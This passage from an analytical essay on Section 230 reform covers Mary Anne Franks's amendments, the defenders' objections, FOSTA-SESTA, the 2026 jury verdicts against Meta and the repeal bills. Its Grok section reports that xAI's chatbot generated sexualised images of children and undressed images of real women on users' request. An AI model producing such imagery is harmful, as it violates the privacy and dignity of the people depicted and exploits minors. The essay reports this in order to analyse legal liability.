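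She therefore narrowed the condition to claims about intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyberharassment, and said Congress should spell out what the condition required. Platforms would have to accept and process reports, try to stop abuse from recurring, and keep records that could identify abusers. They would also have to remove nonconsensual intimate images and anything a court had found unlawful. A separate clause would exclude from immunity sites that deliberately solicit, encourage or keep up such abuse.

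Goldman's objection applies to Franks's wording too. What a platform knew and how it responded are questions of fact, so a plaintiff who plausibly alleged that a platform ignored a complaint could usually proceed to discovery. Franks would count that as a benefit. But her text gives companies no list of duties to follow, and on the broad reading of the revenue clause, even a careful company would lose its immunity under (c)(1).

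### Carve-outs and political neutrality

Citron would also support bills that exempt civil rights or cyberstalking laws from Section 230. Franks acknowledges that exceptions for particular harms would probably help, but she opposes relying on them. She argues that any list of exceptions will leave something out and rank some victims above others. Congress would also have to keep updating the list, which she considers unrealistic because Congress works slowly and the parties often deadlock. She has the same reservations about bills aimed at a single design feature, such as algorithmic amplification.

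Franks rejects on principle making immunity conditional on political neutrality. Senator Josh Hawley proposed that large platforms keep their immunity only if the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, certified them as politically neutral. Representative Louie Gohmert would have required platforms to show posts in chronological order.

Franks and Citron replied that Section 230 was meant to encourage platforms to judge content, and that the First Amendment gives private companies the right to do so. If platforms had to carry everything, as the government must in a public park, they could not remove spam, harassment or nonconsensual pornography. A neutrality rule would therefore penalise the conduct that Franks's amendments are supposed to reward.

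### Grok

In January 2026 a scandal broke over Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X. Users were giving it ordinary photographs of women and asking it to undress them, and Musk blamed the users. The Politic reported estimates that within two weeks Grok had generated 23,000 sexualised images of children and at least 1.8 million posts containing sexualised images of women.

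Franks told the magazine that Section 230, as it stands, does not protect xAI. Even though the user writes the prompt, a company loses the protection if it makes "some kind of contribution or development of the content", which she thought Grok "easily" did. Wyden, the statute's co-author, agrees. He told the technology site Gizmodo (*Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*) that chatbots are not protected "for content they generate".

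Section 230's text supports them, since anyone who develops content even "in part" is a content provider. The case law is less settled. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit held that a housing site that made users answer discriminatory questions was partly responsible for their answers, but not for what they wrote in an open comments box. xAI could compare Grok's prompt to that box, but the comparison is weak because the box displayed what users had typed, whereas Grok produces a picture that no user supplied.

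Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, examined the related problem of Grok's answers when users ask whether a post is genuine, and found that no court had yet stated a clear rule for them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), described divided rulings on other uses of AI. A federal court in California held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court held that the company might lose that protection by using generative AI to improve advertisements, depending on the facts.

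The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* shows that scholars disagree too. Graham Ryan predicts that courts will deny immunity to generative AI that materially contributes to content. Louis Shaheen concludes that the statute does protect such systems because their output stems from users' prompts, though he considers that result harmful.

Franks's phrase "wholly provided by another" would remove most of the doubt, because it would be hard to argue that a user who typed "undress" had wholly provided the resulting image. This is the clearest improvement her drafts make on the existing text. The drafts would also affect cases where someone makes a fake image with another company's software and posts it on X. X has a much stronger defence in those cases today. The image comes wholly from someone else, so under her drafts X's protection would depend on the revenue and indifference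 tests.

Early rulings in lawsuits over such images have dealt with other questions. A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Minnesota passed a law allowing fines of $500,000 per violation for companies that enable users to create fake nude images of real people, and xAI challenged it on free speech grounds. In September 2026 a judge let the state enforce the law while the case continues, MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

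### The federal criminal route

Franks has also pursued new federal criminal laws, which require no change to Section 230 because its immunity does not cover federal crimes. In 2023 she asked Congress to criminalise nonconsensual pornography, sexual extortion, digital forgeries and doxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to abuse).

She was the main drafter of the SHIELD Act, a bill that would make it a crime to distribute private, sexually explicit images or threaten to do so. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew or recklessly disregarded that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy and had not consented. Someone who reasonably believed that the image concerned a matter of public interest would not be guilty. The House included the bill in a larger measure on violence against women in 2021, but the Senate left it out. Franks says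 Republican leaders removed it from a spending bill at the last moment in 2022.

The 2019 version of SHIELD was less strict on platforms than her amendments to Section 230. A platform would have been liable only if it intentionally solicited, or knowingly and predominantly distributed, images that it actually knew violated the law. Earning advertising revenue would not have made it liable.

Congress adopted much of this approach in the Take It Down Act of 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, real or fabricated. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and the FTC enforces that duty. Franks objects to an exception that lets a person who appears in an image distribute it. She told The Politic that a man who secretly films himself with a woman, or edits himself into a fake picture of her,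 might therefore be free to share it. The bill's sponsors repeatedly promised her they would fix this but never did.

The criminal route has some of the faults that Franks finds in carve-outs, because Congress must define each new abuse separately. It also depends on prosecutors to bring cases. Citron wrote in 2023 that none had ever brought a federal case against a website operator for aiding and abetting cyberstalking, although Section 230 had never barred such cases.

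## What do defenders of Section 230 reply, and who has the better evidence?

Defenders of Section 230 mostly accept that online abuse does serious harm. They disagree with Franks about what platforms would do if more people could sue them, and about who would pay for the lawsuits.

### The cost of winning

Mike Masnick argues that most of the suits Section 230 blocks would fail anyway. In Techdirt's *Hillary Clinton Joins The Chorus Of Ignorant Pundits Insisting Section 230 Must Go* (2024), he wrote that liability already falls where it should, on whoever makes the speech unlawful. He expects that without the statute, the First Amendment would eventually stop most frivolous suits, but defending against them until then would be expensive. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a motion to dismiss usually costs a platform between $15,000 and $40,000, while discovery and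 trial can cost hundreds of thousands. Cato relies partly on a 2019 report by Engine, a group that supports startups, so these are estimates from one side of the debate.

Eric Goldman objects to legal tests that depend on the facts of each case because a company that expects to win may still find it cheaper to settle.

Franks answers that losing immunity does not create liability. A bystander who ignores a robbery victim isn't responsible for the robbery, and he risks liability only if he does harm himself, for example by photographing the victim and selling the pictures. She adds that discovery gives information to legislators, regulators and future plaintiffs as well as the person suing. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who testified beside her in April 2024, made the same point. In the hearing transcript, *US House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Section 230* (Miller, 2024),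 Leary said that almost everything the public knows about these companies comes from whistleblowers and a two-year Senate investigation of Backpage.

Franks's bystander comparison does not address Masnick's complaint, which is about the legal bills of defendants who win. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, and Franks's amendments would not change that. Her argument about discovery is better because she accepts that lawsuits cost money and claims that the public gets information in return. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had run a technology company for 30 years, was unconvinced. He told Leary that lawyers, judges and courtrooms all cost society money, and that some law firms sue for profit. Whether the information is worth the expense depends on how many of the blocked suits have merit, and neither side gives a number.

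### Lawful speech

The second objection, which Wilkinson raised in *Zeran*, is that a platform afraid of being sued will remove lawful posts. The Cato Institute sees this danger for posts that discuss harmful subjects in academic, satirical or critical ways. These posts resemble prohibited ones, so a company with few moderators will delete them to be safe, even though no legislator wants to suppress them. Masnick goes further in Techdirt's *Before Advocating To Repeal Section 230, It Helps To First Understand How It Works* (2025), predicting that repeal, or almost any reform so far proposed, would be "a complete disaster for free speech on the internet".

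Franks replies that other businesses built on speech face the risk of being sued. Universities can be sued for discrimination and harassment, and newspapers, book publishers and broadcasters can be sued for what they publish or air. The *New York Times* and Fox News have not collapsed, and they still publish controversial material.

Newspapers are a poor comparison for platforms, because editors choose each article before it appears. When a congressman asked about this, Franks agreed that newspapers are "very heavily curated" and suggested booksellers and television talk shows instead, as Miller records. A bookseller is closer, but most of its stock has already been through a publisher. Another witness at the hearing, the political scientist Allison Stanger, observed that the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* check their sources meticulously because a libel could ruin them. So liability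 does affect what newspapers print, often by improving the reporting. A platform has no reporter to send back to the source, so the cheapest way to deal with a doubtful post is to delete it.

How much lawful speech would disappear also depends on the standard for losing immunity. Franks's drafts require deliberate indifference, but at the same hearing she said that a platform should lose the immunity if it "should have knowledge" of harmful content and does nothing. That second standard would give companies more reason to delete posts, because they could lose immunity over content they didn't know about.

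### Small sites

Large companies can afford lawyers and moderators that small ones often can't. In *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, the writer and activist Doctorow (2026) argues that Section 230 mainly benefits "smallhosts", the individuals and small groups who run message boards or their own servers on networks such as Mastodon. He says that liability for what members post has nearly destroyed the community on an email list he set up for an arts organisation more than 30 years ago. He thinks Meta fears losing its users to smallhosts much more than it fears repeal, which Mark Zuckerberg has repeatedly requested.

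That last claim is doubtful. In 2021 Zuckerberg asked Congress to make large platforms' immunity conditional on having systems to remove unlawful content, which is well short of repeal. In 2026 Meta argued in a federal appeals court for a stronger version of the protection. But even a rule Meta doesn't want could hurt its small competitors more than it hurts Meta.

The Cato Institute cites in support a 2019 study by Masnick, which found that 28 per cent of social media startups succeeded, compared with slightly under 8 per cent of digital music startups. Digital music startups operate under the stricter liability rules of copyright law. The comparison proves little, because a music service usually also has to buy licences from record companies, and that alone could explain many of the failures.

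Franks's written testimony for the 2024 hearing does not answer this objection. The committee's chair asked Stanger about small companies, and Stanger thought the First Amendment would protect them and that they could supervise their own sites more easily than the largest companies can. At another House hearing, Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online abuse, testified that some of the "most malicious" sites are small, according to Communications Daily. She named Omegle, a site run by one person that had connected minors with adults for explicit video.

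Goldberg is right that a small site can do great harm, which is a good reason not to exempt sites by size. But that doesn't help a well-run forum that gets sued anyway, and Franks's reply to this objection is her weakest. Her revenue clause would spare a forum without advertising, but its volunteers would still need a lawyer if someone alleged deliberate indifference.

### Governments and disfavoured speech

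The campaign group Fight for the Future warned in *With 230 repeal bill, Dems target 2026 as year online protest organizing* (2025) that repeal would hurt activists, abortion patients and LGBTQ people. Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, so a state that bans abortion cannot easily let its residents sue a website over users' posts about where to get pills. Without the statute, the website would have to rely on the First Amendment. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* describes the opposite danger from bills that would, in the name of "viewpoint diversity", punish platforms for moderation decisions that lawmakers dislike.

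Franks agrees with much of this. She told Congress that some of the worst recent attacks on free speech had come "in the guise of Section 230 reform". She defended platforms' right to remove posts and argued that a fact-check is itself speech. In testimony to another House committee, Franks (2024) cited *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the government dislikes.

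These arguments protect a platform that wants to take speech down, but they give less protection to one that wants to leave it up while a hostile state encourages people to sue. A court might eventually rule that the Constitution protects the posts, but the platform would have to pay its legal costs until then, and many platforms would delete the posts instead.

### What happened after 2018

Congress has tested these predictions once, when it added a sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 in 2018. The legislation, known as FOSTA-SESTA, also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

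Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk. The Cato Institute reports that other services removed sex education, information about legal sexual activity, and conversations in which sex workers warned one another about dangerous clients. It gives no figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Federal agents also seized Backpage in the month the law took effect, so some of sex workers' losses came from the closure of that site.

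The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's use in June 2021. It found at least 11 criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled platforms in the online commercial sex market. By March 2021, prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case, partly because older laws were already working. No victim had won damages under the new provision. Officials told the office that investigations had become harder as platforms moved overseas. The office did not try to measure how much lawful speech had disappeared.

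Almost nobody was held liable under FOSTA-SESTA, which supports Franks's premise that losing immunity does not make a company liable. But platforms removed lawful material anyway, as her opponents predicted. Franks can fairly reply that the law targeted a subject, sex, while her amendments would target a kind of conduct. Platforms might react less drastically to a test of their own behaviour, though Wilkinson's worry about platforms removing posts because someone complained would remain.

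### Penney's survey

The experience with FOSTA-SESTA is not evidence against Franks's argument that abuse also reduces speech. To show that a law against abuse could increase speech, she and Citron rely on 2017 research by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. He asked more than a thousand American internet users how they would behave under several hypothetical legal changes, including a law against online harassment. Franks and Citron cite his finding that the harassment law would encourage women to speak and share more.

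The survey is weaker evidence than they need. People were predicting how they would behave under a hypothetical law, and that law punished harassers, whereas Franks wants to expose platforms to lawsuits. Penney also asked about personal legal notices, modelled on those that copyright owners send. These were among the things most likely to make people say less, and women were more likely than men to be deterred. A system that makes platforms answerable for complaints would probably generate many notices.

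In her House testimony, Franks cited Penney's *Slate* article "Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?" for a different claim, that abuse silences people. Two other works she cites in the testimony are more relevant to whether abuse drives women out of public life: a 2020 article by Caitlin Ring Carlson and Haley Witt on the harassment of American women journalists, and a Carnegie Endowment report on abuse of women in politics. The survey is the closest she has to evidence on the separate question of whether suing platforms would bring those women back.

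### The verdicts of 2026

In 2026, two juries decided the kind of case that Section 230 had usually kept from trial. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms to be addictive to young users. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of children.

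These plaintiffs got to trial by suing over the companies' own conduct, such as how they designed their products and what they told the public. Franks has long argued that (c)(1) does not cover such claims. The verdicts also show that at least some of the suits defenders call frivolous can succeed before a jury. But the plaintiffs won with Section 230 in force and without any of her amendments. Leary (2026), in *From the Courtroom to Congress*, told senators that the verdicts make federal legislation more urgent. One could as easily conclude that the courts are correcting themselves, at least for claims about design. The verdicts would not have helped Kenneth Zeran, whose complaint was about the posts themselves.

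It is too early to know whether the platforms will respond by making their products safer or by removing more speech.

### A defence, not a right to avoid trial

Individuals, school districts and states have thousands of similar suits pending in a federal court in California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of the claims under Section 230 and let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately. A defendant can normally appeal only after the whole case ends, but an exception covers rulings that could not be corrected later. For example, someone with a right not to stand trial loses that right permanently once the trial takes place.

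The Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) that Section 230 gives platforms no right to avoid trial. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for three judges, reasoned that if a trial court wrongly rejects a defence to liability, an appeals court can correct the mistake after judgment. Meta pointed to the words "No cause of action may be brought" in subsection (e)(3), but she read them as part of a rule that overrides inconsistent state laws. She wrote that Congress says so plainly when it wants to spare a defendant the trial itself, and quoted an antitrust statute that grants a "right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

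That phrase fairly describes what Masnick values in Section 230, but Congress did not put it in the statute. The digital rights group EFF called the result "absurd" and contrary to the statute's text, its goals and the court's earlier decisions. Nguyen conceded that the court had sometimes written "immunity from suit", but only loosely, in cases where the wording did not affect the outcome.

The practical change is smaller than the reaction suggests. Platforms can still move to dismiss, and judges can still grant the motion. Gonzalez Rogers had called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims before her. Platforms lose only an automatic second attempt at dismissal if the trial judge denies the motion. The federal appeals court in Denver adopted the same rule in 2016, but the rule matters more in California, where many of the companies are.

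Franks also gains less than she might have hoped. Nguyen accepted Franks's history, writing that Congress wanted to protect services that moderate in good faith. But Nguyen repeated the court's established view that (c)(1) covers all decisions about whether to post, edit or remove other people's content. On that view, (c)(1) also bars any claim based on a duty to monitor that content, so a platform that does nothing about it still has the defence.

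The states' trial was due to begin that same week, according to *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt to* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. Later in August Meta settled with state attorneys general, and both sides can cite the settlement. Defenders have always said that a company that cannot get a case dismissed early will settle, whatever the merits. Franks can answer that Meta would have had little reason to negotiate without the pressure of a trial. Meta could easily have afforded to fight on, so its decision is weak evidence of what the same pressure would do to a small forum.

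### Repeal

Some senators want to go much further than Franks's amendments. Lindsey Graham introduced the US Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) in December 2025 with Dick Durbin and eight others, five Republicans and five Democrats in all. The bill would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law, so that people harmed online could sue, according to Durbin's office in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). It went to the Commerce Committee, where senators of both parties largely rejected the idea of repeal at a March 2026 hearing, Lima-Strong (2026) reported. Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley renewed the call for repeal after the two verdicts.

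Franks has proposed amending Section 230, not repealing it. She told the House in 2024 that Congress should concentrate on (c)(1) and "largely leave (c)(2) where it is", according to Miller's transcript. Stanger, sitting beside her, wanted (c)(1) abolished. Franks did not call for that, but she spoke of limiting the immunity under (c)(1) "if it's going to be given at all", which suggests that she would not much mind its abolition.

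The Graham–Durbin bill would also abolish (c)(2), which in Franks's view gives platforms "extra procedural protection" on top of their First Amendment right to remove posts. Full repeal would end that protection, and a court could again treat a service that moderates users' posts as their publisher, as Justice Ain treated Prodigy.
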